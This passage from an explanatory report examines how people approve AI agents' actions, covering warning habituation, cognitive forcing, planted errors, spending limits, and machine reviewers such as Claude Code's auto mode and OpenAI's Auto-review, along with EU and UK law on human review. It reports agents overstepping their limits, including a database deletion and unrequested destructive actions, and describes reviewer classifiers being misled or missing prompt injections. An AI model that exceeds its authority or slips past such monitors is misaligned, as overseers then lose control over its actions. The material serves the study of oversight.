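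The students had memorised which permissions to refuse, so they mainly needed to look at the screen. An owner who looks at a payment card still has to work out which details might be wrong. Changing the colours and layout every time might even make a changed account number harder to spot.

Developers could instead save a distinctive design for the actions that matter most. *The Fog of Warnings* reports an online experiment in which people who had got used to a frequent, harmless notification paid less attention to a security warning they saw only once. The effect depended on how similar the two looked, and the researchers ruled out tiredness as the cause.

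### Swiping and retyping

Swiping and retyping force people to interact with the line that matters. In *Harder to Ignore?* (2014), Bravo-Lillo and colleagues repeated the experiment, varying how many dialogs people saw before the instruction changed. With these two designs, seeing more dialogs first did not reduce the share of people who responded to the change. The researchers concluded that the designs appeared resilient to habituation.

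Busse, Fahl and colleagues (2019) retested the plain dialog and the swipe with the original software, and their results in *Replication* support only part of that conclusion. The percentages below come from the counts in their paper, which also lists the 2014 results.

| Dialogs seen before the change | Plain, 2014 | Swipe, 2014 | Plain, 2019 | Swipe, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 58% | 28% | 55% |
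| 3 | 40% | 58% | 22% | 44% |
| 20 | 21% | 55% | 15% | 37% |

Swiping beat the plain dialog every time. But in the replication, its success rate fell by about a third between one dialog and twenty, a drop unlikely to be due to chance alone. In the 2013 experiment, the first swipe took a median of 37 seconds, mostly because people had to learn what to do, and later ones took less than five. People swiping that quickly may be moving the mouse across the words without reading them.

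In both studies the dialogs were the whole task, and people could stop early by following the instruction. An owner paying suppliers has other things to think about and gets no such reward. When Busse and colleagues added a small bonus that people lost if they approved a message from an unknown sender, the share of wrong answers fell by 12 to 14 percentage points. So having something to lose made people more careful, much as it did in the maze experiments.

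Retyping drew the most attention but didn't guarantee a safe decision. Of the 96 people who had to retype "Miicr0s0ft" if they wanted the plug-in, 31 installed it. Afterwards, 23 of those 31 could pick the misspelled name from a list, so they had apparently seen it and installed the plug-in anyway. In pilot tests, people who did this often said their antivirus software would protect them. The other eight installers couldn't identify the name even though they had typed it. Similarly, an owner could type a thief's account number correctly and still pay the thief.

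### Typing a name or matching a number

Some services already require typing before a drastic action. GitHub, which hosts code, makes users type a repository's name before they delete it. This can stop someone who has the wrong repository open, because the name they expect won't match the one on the screen, but not someone who has forgotten that a colleague still needs the repository. Users can get around the check by pasting the name, which is why Bravo-Lillo and colleagues disabled pasting in their experiment. There don't seem to be any published figures on how many mistaken deletions such checks prevent.

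An AI agent that controls the user's browser can type the name itself, so typed confirmation is evidence of a person's approval only if the agent has no access to the box.

*Number matching* protects login approvals. An attacker with a stolen password can keep sending login requests to the victim's phone until the victim taps "Approve" to make them stop. In 2022 a contractor for the ride-hailing company Uber eventually accepted a request, and the attacker got in. With number matching, the login screen shows a number that the user must type into an app on their phone. When an attacker is logging in, the number appears on the attacker's screen, so the victim can't approve the request just by tapping. Microsoft made number matching compulsory for approval requests in its Authenticator app in 2023.

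Number matching doesn't rely on careful reading, because the victim can't approve an attacker's login without the number shown on the attacker's screen. Attackers can still get round it by phoning the victim, posing as technical support and reading out the number, or by displaying it on a fake login page.

It would do much less for an agent's payment. The owner did ask for the payment, so they would have the number in front of them and could copy it without looking at the payee. A more useful design would hide the account number the agent entered and ask the owner to type the last four digits from the firm's own supplier records, so the system could compare the two. This design is untested, and it would fail if the owner took the digits from the forged invoice, because they would match and the payment would go through.

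### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

*Cognitive forcing* means designing a task so that people have to think for themselves before or while they see a machine's answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested it with 199 people. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, and chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested an answer and explained it, but misidentified the main source of carbohydrates a quarter of the time.

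Some participants saw the AI's suggestion immediately, and some of these also saw a note when the AI was uncertain. The others got one of three forcing designs, in which they had to click a button to see the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or make an initial choice that they could revise after seeing it.

| When the AI was wrong about the main carbohydrate source | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs | No AI |
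|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI | 64% | 48% | |
| Chose the right ingredient | 8% | 27% | 49% |

The forcing designs reduced *overreliance*, meaning agreement with the AI when it was wrong, by 16 percentage points. But people who never saw the AI's wrong answer did much better than both groups that did. For the complete decision, including the replacement, overreliance fell only from 30% to 26%, which could be due to chance. Across all questions, including those the AI got right, the forcing designs didn't improve accuracy. The three designs did about equally well, so the study can't show that deciding first is better than waiting.

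People rated the forcing designs as more complex and, on average, liked them slightly less, though the difference in liking was within the range of chance. Individual ratings showed more clearly that, when the AI was wrong, people tended to do worst with the systems they liked and trusted most. A company that chooses its approval screen based on user preference could easily choose one that makes users less careful.

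The benefit was more consistent among people who enjoy demanding mental work, a trait called *need for cognition*. In the higher-scoring half of participants, overreliance fell from 77% to 57%. In the other half it fell from 50% to 37%, a difference that could be due to chance, although they too found the right ingredient more often. The higher-scoring half also liked the forcing designs less than the ordinary ones, while the others didn't mind them. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that stricter designs might therefore suit people less inclined to think hard.

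A newer experiment, closer to an agent's work, had less encouraging results. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), 214 people reviewed GPT-4o's plans and drafts for five writing tasks. Three of the tasks contained a planted error. One group only had to click "Proceed". A second had to pick a step in the plan and identify the assumption behind it. A third had to choose the most critical step and consider what would happen if it failed. A fourth did both.

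None of the exercises significantly reduced overreliance compared with the "Proceed" button. People who identified assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts, people who imagined a failure accepted the most, and the "Proceed" group fell in between. But in an analysis that adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, identifying assumptions was associated with less accurate feedback than the button. Because the apparent effect of identifying assumptions changed direction between analyses, these results are poor grounds for adding a step to every approval.

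Participants often examined more steps than they had to, so they weren't just clicking through the exercises. They rated the double exercise the most helpful, although it didn't make them measurably more accurate than the button did. Timing may explain some of the difference from the earlier study. These participants read the draft and rated how ready it was before the exercise began, whereas Buçinca's designs came before the AI's answer. GPT-4o is now old, but everyone saw the same saved drafts, so a newer model would matter mainly if its errors were harder or easier to spot.

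If owners have to decide before seeing a prefilled action, they lose some of the time that the agent was supposed to save. An owner who has to write an email before seeing the agent's draft hardly needs the agent. Asking for one detail, such as the amount the owner expects to pay, would take much less time. It would expose an extra zero in the amount, but not a wrong account number.

### Blanks and planted errors

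Draft One, made by the police equipment company Axon, drafts police reports from the audio of officers' body cameras. Where it needs a detail, it leaves a gap in brackets, and the officer has to fill in or delete each gap before submitting the report. To test officers' attention, a police department can also have the software insert obvious errors that the officer must find and remove.

People can't rubber-stamp a blank field, because it contains nothing to accept. But in the UK tax experiment, people who started from a blank field entered the right amount less often than those who got a correct prefilled figure. Blanks also draw attention away from the surrounding text, so an officer could fill in every gap carefully and skim the sentences in between.

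An absurd sentence in the middle of a report tests whether the officer read that far, but not whether they compared the report with what happened. An officer could delete it and still leave in a plausible sentence that attributes a remark to the wrong person. To test whether officers catch that kind of mistake, Axon would have to plant plausible errors, and any that an officer missed could end up in a criminal case unless the software removed them.

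Outsiders can't easily tell how well this works. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, reported in 2025 that Draft One doesn't keep the original draft, so nobody can later compare it with the officer's final version. There also seems to be no public data on how many departments use the inserted errors or how often officers miss them.

Airports have a more developed version called *threat image projection*. The X-ray system occasionally adds a picture of a weapon to the image of a real passenger's bag. It then shows the screener that the weapon was fake, whether they flagged it or missed it. The system records each result, so the fake weapons keep screeners alert and also help measure their catch rate.

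Planted faults could keep reviewers of an agent's actions alert by making faults less rare and by giving reviewers feedback they otherwise seldom get. Some evidence from other settings supports the idea that feedback helps. Dissanayake's programmers caught more defects after seeing their earlier results. In Busse and colleagues' study, participants who lost more money on their first mistake made slightly fewer mistakes afterwards, though the correlation was weak.

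The first idea may require planting many bad payments. Suppose one in every 1,000 of an agent's payments is bad, and the firm plants 20 more per 1,000. About 2% of the payments the owner reviews would then be bad. At that rate, people in Fleck and Mitroff's search task still missed many targets. If each review takes a minute and costs a dollar, checking the planted payments would cost $20. If the one real bad payment puts $500 at stake, the planted payments would have to raise the owner's chance of catching it by at least four percentage points to be worth it.

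The firm also has to make sure that no planted payment goes through. Anthropic did this in its test of Claude Code by changing only the text on the screen. If the owner starts to assume that every odd payment is a test, they may flag a real forgery without warning anyone, so the system should show immediately whether a flagged payment was planted.

### What 30 catches out of 50 can show

Suppose a firm plants 50 errors over several months and its reviewers catch 30. The estimated catch rate is 30 / 50, or 60%. To see how far chance could have shifted this, start with the standard error:

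√(0.6 × 0.4 / 50) ≈ 0.069

Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of about 14 percentage points, so the 95% interval is roughly 46% to 74%. The Wilson method, which is more reliable for small samples, gives 46% to 72%. The firm can be fairly confident that its reviewers miss more than a quarter of errors like these, but it can't tell whether they catch more than half.

Detecting an improvement is harder. If the firm redesigns its approval card and reviewers then catch 36 of another 50 planted errors, the catch rate appears to be up 12 points. But the 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of about 6 points to a rise of about 30, so the new card might have made no difference. Halving the margin of error would take four times as many planted errors.

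These calculations treat each error as an independent trial. If ten reviewers saw five errors each, and two of the reviewers never read anything, the 50 results would be less informative about reviewers in general than 50 independent trials.

A catch rate also lets the firm estimate how many real errors got through. If reviewers catch 60% of all errors and caught 12 real ones in the same period, there were about 20 in total and they missed about eight. The Wilson interval for the catch rate gives a range of about 5 to 14 missed errors, which would be wider if it also allowed for chance in the number of real errors caught.

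Planting errors works only if they are as hard to spot as real ones, and Dissanayake's silent defects varied widely in how hard they were to spot. The safest source is probably the firm's own record of mistakes that the agent made and somebody found only after the payment or email had gone out.

### What the extra effort costs

Swiping added three or four seconds to each dialog even after practice, which costs at most about 7 cents if the owner's time is worth $60 an hour. In the replication, swiping raised the catch rate for the changed instruction after 20 dialogs from 15% to 37%. If it did the same for bad payments, it would break even with $500 at stake in each payment when about 0.06% of payments were bad. A 30-second wait costs 50 cents each time, and an owner who approves forty payments a day would spend 20 minutes waiting.

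Friction also makes people less likely to approve harmless actions. When people had to retype the permission that the game requested, only 2 of 28 granted access to all their files. But 7 of 30 (23%) approved the harmless request, compared with 57% of those who saw the plain dialog. An owner can't abandon a supplier's bill as easily as a game, and is more likely to look for a way around the control.

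The easiest way to avoid added friction is often to change a setting. Most Claude Code users had already turned off some prompts, even though each took only one click to approve. People also react differently to friction. In *Drag or Traction*, one designer found it "liberating", while another, who had copied the AI's output word for word, rejected it outright. If users can turn a control off, the people who need it most may be the first to do so. An employer can lock the setting, but that doesn't ensure that users think during the delay.

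Some designs add effort in the wrong place. Typing the supplier's name before a payment draws attention to the one detail a forger is sure to get right. On tax forms, the lock in the UK experiment made correcting a wrong figure harder than accepting it. Van Dijk's accuracy confirmation helped only with errors that cost people money. For payments, the extra step should come before approval, be about the account number, and appear only when that number is new. Refusing or editing the payment should still take one click.

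## What can replace approval of every action?

If an extra step appears only when an account number is new, most payments go through with a quick click or none. Developers can replace approval of every action in four main ways, which differ in what the person still decides.

| Substitute | What the person decides | When | What would probably happen to the forged invoice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan approval | What the agent should do | Before it starts | It gets through, because the plan has no account number yet |
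| Standing limits | What the agent may do without asking | Once, in advance | The system blocks it if the limit names the real account |
| Undo | Whether to reverse a result | Afterwards | The firm saves the money only if somebody notices in time |
| Machine reviewer | The cases the reviewer passes on | When asked | It gets through if the reviewer can't check the account |

### Approving the plan

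In the older side panel of Claude's Chrome extension, Claude lists the websites it intends to use and describes how it will do the job. The user can approve the plan or ask for changes. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, once the user approves the plan, Claude works within it by itself. It asks before using any other site and before sensitive actions such as downloading a file.

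One plan can replace dozens of prompts, so habituation is less likely, and Claude Code's users do reject 39% of plans. But a short plan can be too vague to settle whether a particular step is allowed. Wang and colleagues make this point about instructions such as "fix this bug", and it also applies to a plan to "pay the supplier".

The newer side panel, which runs as a Cowork session, doesn't give the user a plan to approve. Claude may ask a question or two before it starts work. If the user has chosen manual approval, Claude asks before each action, but the default is automatic approval.

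### Setting limits in advance

A standing limit is a rule that software can enforce without judging anyone's intentions. Wang and colleagues give the example of letting an agent read files in one project folder. The computer gets the same answer every time it checks a request against the rule, and nobody has to stay alert.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, uses separate signed records for approving one basket and for giving an agent authority to buy later. If the user is present, the agent fills a basket and the user signs a *cart mandate* covering the exact items and price. The signature binds this final click to that basket, because it won't match if the basket changes. If the user won't be present, they sign an *intent mandate* beforehand. It sets conditions, such as product type and maximum price, and the agent can buy without asking again if the purchase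 meets them.

The protocol is for shopping, but the owner in the invoice example could use the same idea and let the agent pay one supplier up to $600 a month, to one account, until June. The system would then refuse a transfer to the thief's account even if the owner was asleep. But if the rule named only the supplier and not the account, it could allow the theft.

In the cost formula from earlier, a spending cap reduces the possible loss (L) instead of improving the catch rate, so it is useful against faults that no reviewer would see. It does not stop a wrong payment below the cap, and a cap low enough to prevent all serious losses might also block ordinary bills.

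Limits also tend to widen. Wang and colleagues describe how each click on "always allow" adds a permission, while nothing in the product removes old ones. They link the deletion of a production database by Replit's coding agent in July 2025 to limits that were too broad. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that a sizable minority of OpenAI staff had allowed their coding agent to run any command beginning with "python". An expiry date on each permission would help, because the owner would have to reconsider it.

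Developers can set limits that users can't remove. According to Anthropic's guide, Claude in Chrome may not make purchases, create accounts or permanently delete emails, whatever the user has allowed. These bans prevent some of the worst mistakes, but they also rule out much of the work someone might want an agent to finish.

### Relying on undo

Gmail's "Undo Send" holds a message for five to 30 seconds after the user presses send. The user can cancel it during that time but can't take it back afterward.

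An agent could hold its emails for longer, perhaps an hour, and send the owner one list of everything about to go out. The owner could read the list between other jobs. But the emails would now go out unless the owner stopped them, so an owner who never opened the list would approve them all by default.

Many actions can't be undone. A firm can usually cancel a payment scheduled for tomorrow, but an instant transfer arrives within seconds, and a thief won't return it voluntarily. A second email can correct a wrong date in the first, but it can't take back a confidential attachment sent to a supplier. A deleted file can be recovered only if a copy exists.

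Irreversible actions may be rare enough for a person to review each one. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used Claude to classify nearly a million tool calls by agents built on its models. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, an agent that asked for confirmation only before irreversible actions would interrupt about eight times per 1,000 tool calls. But nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, where developers can reverse most changes. An agent that answers emails or pays bills would need to interrupt much more often.

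### How auto mode works

Claude Code's auto mode gives most approval decisions to a machine reviewer, which Anthropic calls a *classifier*. Anthropic described the process in March 2026:

1. When the user enters auto mode, Claude Code sets aside their broadest permission rules, such as those allowing any shell command. Narrow rules still apply.
2. Actions on a fixed allowlist run immediately. These include reading and searching files, which change nothing.
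3. Edits to files inside the project folder also run without a check. Anthropic's reasoning is that the user can review them with version control, software that keeps earlier versions of files.
4. Other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to the classifier. Its first stage gives a quick yes or no, and its instructions tell it to lean towards blocking.
5. If the first stage objects, a second stage considers the same material and reasons about it before deciding.
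6. If the second stage also objects, Claude receives the reason and looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks the user. If it is running with no user to ask, it stops.

The second stage reduces unnecessary blocks. In 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, the first stage alone would have wrongly blocked 8.5%, compared with 0.4% for both stages together.

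The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic removes Claude's explanations from the classifier's input so that Claude can't argue for a dangerous action. It also removes the files and web pages Claude has read, because they could contain a prompt injection. A separate check scans that material and warns Claude about suspicious instructions.

Anthropic acknowledges that, as a result, the classifier can't distinguish a job Claude looked up from one it invented when Claude cancels a job the user never named. A classifier with the same design that checked a prefilled payment would receive the owner's request to pay an invoice and the proposed transfer, but not the invoice. It couldn't detect even a copying error in the account number. The scan for hidden instructions might not detect a forged invoice either, because a false account number isn't an instruction.

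### How much harm does it stop?

The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's study, and its rate, unlike the human testers', stayed level as sessions got longer.

It did slightly worse on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted, missing 17%, or about nine. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected these actions from sessions where an employee had refused them or someone had flagged them later, so the set leaves out any that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for a classifier to recognise.

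In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a request to "clean up" a set of proposed code changes doesn't clearly give permission to overwrite their history. More computing power may not fix this kind of mistake, since sometimes only the user knows what they meant.

Among the flagged sessions that Anthropic graded, 2.4% of those in auto mode and 6.3% of those with manual approval involved serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested. Anthropic says this difference appeared at every level of severity it tested.

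Users chose their own mode, so this wasn't a controlled comparison. Anthropic's documentation recommends manual approval for sensitive work, so manually approved sessions may have involved more production databases and other things that are easy to damage. The two groups may also have differed in skill or session length. The sample came only from accounts whose holders had agreed to let Anthropic use their data.

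The figures are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose people run 10,000 sessions in each mode, and the safety systems flag 1,000 of the auto mode sessions but only 300 of the manual ones. At the published rates, 24 of the flagged auto mode sessions would contain serious harm, compared with 19 of the flagged manual ones. Anthropic hasn't published how often it flagged sessions in each mode, so the comparison can't show which mode leads to less harm overall.

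### From code to email

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced auto mode on March 24 as a research preview. Anthropic then still recommended using it in isolated environments, where a mistake could do little damage. The company made it available to all Claude Code users on July 10 and made it the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from August 14.

On October 22, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on those plans the following week. According to Anthropic, current versions of Claude Code start in auto mode on every plan when used in a terminal or the VS Code editor. For Cowork, Anthropic says the new default is still rolling out on Team plans. Enterprise customers' new tasks start with manual approval, except in the Chrome side panel, where automatic approval is already the default.

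The published tests haven't kept up with this expansion. Anthropic notes that the safety data in its August post are specifically for Claude Code. Outside security experts tried to get dangerous actions past the check in Chrome, but the guide that mentions this gives no results. A Cowork user therefore can't infer from the 89% figure how often the classifier would stop an email to the wrong person.

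The Chrome guide tells people to stay close and review what Claude does, or consider switching back to manual approval, when the work involves money, important files or messages sent in their name. Those categories cover most of the prefilled actions a person would worry about. In March, Anthropic had similarly called auto mode "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure".

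### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI released a similar feature for Codex in April 2026. The agent still works inside its *sandbox*, a restricted part of the computer with limits on files and network access. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, these limits stay the same and only the reviewer changes. When Codex requests an action outside the sandbox, a separate agent, rather than the user, reviews it.

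Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Codex carried out 9,280 inside the sandbox. Manual approval would have interrupted people for each of the other 720, but Auto-review approved 713 of them and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

Auto-review's approval rate was therefore 99%, but that doesn't measure how many bad actions got through. In OpenAI's tests on artificial examples, Auto-review refused 90.3% of actions in which the agent overstepped. It refused 99.3% of prompt injection cases involving remote code, stolen secrets or outside uploads, and 90.2% when the test also included destructive deletions and altered data. The researchers often agreed with Auto-review that the cases it allowed weren't serious.

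OpenAI doesn't present the feature as a guarantee of security, and its testers were sometimes able to mislead the reviewer. Trębacz and colleagues also warn against relying on it to catch a model deliberately hiding its aims, because such a model could make a harmful request look harmless.

### Who checks the machine reviewer?

Wang and colleagues object that using one language model to guard another is circular, because an attack that fools the agent may also fool its guard. They wrote in their survey of products as of April 2026 that no deployed system trusted a language model alone to decide whether an action was safe. But auto mode was already letting a model approve commands by then, although only as a preview and with the user as a fallback.

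Even without an attacker, the two models may also share blind spots. Vaughan (2026) notes that the reviewer in Codex belongs to the same model family as the agent. Data on code reviews suggest that reviewers leave fewer comments on work from their own product, although they may still catch as many faults.

Trębacz and colleagues reply that separating the roles still helps. The main agent has a task to finish and may treat approval as an obstacle, while the reviewer only has to decide whether one action should run. Anthropic's removal of Claude's explanations serves a similar purpose. Neither measure gives the reviewer information that both models lack. A reviewer model from another company might make different mistakes, but it would still need the firm's records to identify the supplier's account.

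Vendors also produced most of the favourable evidence, and some of it is weak. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll company, include a block, and cites this as evidence that the classifier works. But at a false-block rate of 0.4%, about 10% of sessions with 26 harmless tool calls would include at least one block.

Outside testers have provided some better evidence. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the classifier in a two-week pilot and suggested improvements. After Anthropic made changes, the miss rate on Apollo's artificial attacks, including a set Anthropic had never seen, fell from 12% to 7%.

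Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded, on average, against Anthropic's latest models with no permission checks, so nearly all of the protection came from the models' own resistance to the attacks. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 19.03% succeeded in Codex's unrestricted mode and 5.83% with Auto-review. Some of that reduction may come from the sandbox, which the unrestricted mode removes. OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published these results.

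The first independent evaluation of auto mode was much less favourable. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 requests to cancel jobs, delete old files or code branches, and restart services. They placed things the user had authorised next to similar things the user hadn't. One request was just "my stale job for ticket 4812 could use attention".

Claude attempted 142 unsafe actions, and auto mode allowed 115 of them (81.0%). Those 115 include edits inside the project folder, which the classifier never reviews. Of the 91 unsafe actions it did review, the classifier allowed 64 (70.3%). It also blocked 22 of the 69 safe actions it reviewed (31.9%). The share of tasks that Claude completed safely rose only from 29.7% without permission checks to 32.8% with auto mode.

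Ji and colleagues say their miss rates aren't comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because they built the tasks to be difficult. Their study used one model in April, and Anthropic has since given the classifier more information, such as whether a code repository is public. The study also had no human reviewers, so it doesn't show that people would have done better.

Still, people often give ambiguous instructions. An owner who asks an agent to "reply to Sam" may know two Sams, and a reviewer that sees only the request and the draft can't tell which one the owner meant, though the owner would know at a glance. This is a good reason to send doubtful cases back to the owner, who would then get a few questions they can answer instead of a long run of routine prompts.

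Ji and colleagues also question whether auto mode should rely on undo for project files. Version control lets people review edits, but they are less likely to do so when an agent makes them in an automated session.

### Do experienced users supervise less?

Before auto mode existed, many people had already begun to move away from approving each action. Anthropic's February study found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while people who had reached 750 sessions used it in over 40%. At that time, no classifier checked the automatically approved actions either.

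Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% among people with about ten sessions. A turn is one stretch of work by Claude. Anthropic concludes that people may keep overseeing Claude as they gain experience, but by watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong instead of approving each step.

The Decoder was less positive about the same data, concluding that experienced users grant more freedom but "don't intervene much more often". The reasons for interrupting partly support this view. Only 32% of interruptions in Anthropic's sample were to supply missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and others because users wanted to take the next step themselves. If experienced users had the same mix of reasons, they interrupted to supply context or corrections in about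 3% of turns.

The comparison may also reflect who kept using the product. It covers people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by the time of the study had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have worked differently from the start. Anthropic adds that they may take on harder tasks, which need more input, and that everyone started with manual approval because it was Claude Code's default at the time.

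Between August and December 2025, the average number of times Anthropic employees intervened per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The employees may have been paying less attention, or Claude may have needed less help.

The study supports the claim that supervision shifts from approving actions to watching and interrupting, but it can't show whether this works as well, because it counts interruptions and not the harmful actions that people stopped or missed. Watching is a better substitute for approval in coding than in most office work. A developer who sees an agent editing the wrong file can stop it and restore the old version, but stopping an agent after it has emailed a confidential attachment to the wrong supplier doesn't undo the email.

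## Does a click count as human review in law?

Some laws require a person to take part in certain decisions, so an organisation can't always replace approval with spending limits, an undo option or a machine reviewer. Other laws, mostly about contracts, determine whether a click binds the person who made it. Someone who clicks without reading is usually bound by the click, even though it usually doesn't count as taking part in the decision under the first kind of law.

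### When has a person taken part?

Suppose a benefits office has an agent that reads each claim, works out which ones fail and drafts the refusal letters. A caseworker approves 200 of these refusals a day, which leaves 2.4 minutes for each in an eight-hour day without breaks.

In the EU, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions "based solely on ..." that change someone's legal position or affect them about as seriously. Refusing a benefit has such an effect, so Article 22 applies unless the caseworker's click counts as human involvement. The article doesn't define how much a person has to do. Under EU guidelines, which the Dutch data protection authority quotes in *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), organisations can't escape the rule "by fabricating human involvement". According to *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*,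 from the Spanish regulator AEPD, the reviewer also needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

The EU's Court of Justice went further in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA said it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions. The court held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. If the score had counted only as preparation, the agency would have owed the woman no explanation, and the bank generally couldn't have given one.

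On this reasoning, the agent's drafted refusal could count as the decision and the click as a formality. But SCHUFA and the lender were separate organisations, whereas the benefits office both prepares and approves the refusals, so it can't pass responsibility for an explanation to someone else. The court also didn't say how much checking by the lender would have been enough. And if a caseworker agrees with nearly every draft, the approval rate alone doesn't show whether the caseworker is careless or the agent is very accurate.

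A Dutch case is closer to that of a person who clicks to approve without reading. Uber had deactivated drivers' accounts for alleged fraud and argued that its employees had reviewed the cases. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) reports that the court found these reviews to be only a symbolic act. The Dutch regulator's much larger case against Uber, which led to a fine of €824,990,000 in August 2026, is less informative here because it concerned deactivations with a "complete absence of human intervention", according to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026). PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* reports that Uber has appealed.

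Article 22 has applied since May 2018, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting it to give companies more freedom to automate. The digital rights group EDRi found in *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that a compromise text governments were discussing appeared to drop the change. Governments were still negotiating the wider package in May 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Presidency revised compromise text on the Digital Omnibus* (2026).

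Britain has already replaced its version of the rule on automated decisions. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, in full force since February 5, 2026, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK data regulator, says in its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), that for involvement to be meaningful, the reviewer must be trained, take the relevant data into account, and be able to change the outcome before it affects anyone. They must do this for every decision, so spot checks aren't enough.

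The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* applies the test to a hiring manager who uses software that marks job applicants red, amber or green. The manager was trained to review every score, but only glances at the red candidates before rejecting them. The ICO considers those rejections solely automated, although a person clicked. Successful candidates in the same process may get a real human decision. The guidance was still unfinished in mid-November 2026, when *AdTech 3.0* (2026) listed it as forthcoming.

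The same British act sets a much lower bar for human involvement in decisions by the intelligence services. These count as entirely automated only if no human has "an opportunity" to accept, reject or influence them. An approval button would seem to provide that opportunity, even if people click it without reading what they are approving.

California's new privacy rules are closer to the ordinary British test. A reviewer must know how to interpret the software's output, analyse it together with other information, and have authority to change the decision, according to Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits*. The regulations took effect on January 1, 2026, but the duties for automated decisions apply only from January 1, 2027 (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining automated decision-making*). The rules cover businesses, so they would not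 apply to a public benefits office but could apply to a private lender that worked the same way.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act mainly governs how developers build "high-risk" systems, including those that public authorities use to assess claims for essential benefits. Developers must enable the people overseeing such a system to understand its limits, override its output and stop it. Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of what the article calls automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on the system. Awareness may not help much, since wrong advice misled even physicians trained in AI literacy.

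The AI Act's duties for benefits systems were due to start in August 2026. A July amendment moved the date to December 2, 2027, according to the National Law Review.

### Two hundred refusals a day

The EU guidelines and the ICO's draft guidance lead to similar answers for the caseworker. The answers below are likely but not settled, because no court has ruled on these exact facts.

| What the caseworker does | Likely status of the refusals | Reason |
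|---|---|---|
| Approves without reading | Solely automated | The click is a token gesture |
| Reads each letter but never the claim | Solely automated | The caseworker ignores relevant data |
| Reads one claim in ten and approves the rest unread | About 180 of 200 solely automated | Spot checks don't cover the others |
| Reads every claim but may not change the result | Solely automated | The caseworker has no authority |
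| Reads every claim and can change the result | Human decisions | The caseworker can influence each outcome |

None of the tests sets a minimum review time. A caseworker might need less than 2.4 minutes to confirm that a required document is missing, but far longer to assess a disability claim with years of medical records. Timing can still be strong evidence of whether a review was real, as it was when Cigna's doctors signed denials in bulk.

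A quota can also prevent a caseworker from using authority they formally have. Simmons & Simmons' *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* describes an example from the EU's data protection supervisor in which advisers were allowed to override a system's classifications, but heavy workloads, poor training, unclear guidelines and pressure from their organisation often prevented them from intervening effectively.

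The caseworker in the last row passes the legal test even if they miss most of the wrong refusals, as the physicians in Biro's study missed most of the faulty drafts. The European Data Protection Supervisor's definition comes closer to measuring success, because it counts oversight as effective when it has a "tangible, positive impact on outcomes", for example by preventing harm (EDPS, 2025). The caseworker's office could test for such an impact by planting wrong refusals and counting how many the caseworker stopped, but Article 22 doesn't require it to.

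Failing the test has different consequences in the EU and Britain. In the EU, a solely automated refusal is unlawful unless an exception applies. For a benefits office, the most relevant exception is a national law that authorises such decisions and protects the people affected. In Britain, the office may usually let software decide, as long as the office tells claimants, lets them make their case and contest the decision, and provides human intervention when they ask. The rules are stricter for health data, which many disability claims contain.

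So a British office can either review every refusal properly or accept that the software decides and provide the safeguards. The safeguards may sometimes catch more errors, because a caseworker who reconsiders ten contested refusals has more time for each than one who approves 200, and the claimant can point to a fact the agent missed. But this depends on claimants contesting refusals, and PPC Land cites a survey by the Dutch regulator in which nearly two in five residents didn't know they had a right to human intervention.

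### Who is bound by the click?

Most prefilled actions don't decide anything important about a person, so these tests don't apply to them. If an agent orders office chairs, the legal question is more likely to be who pays when the order is wrong.

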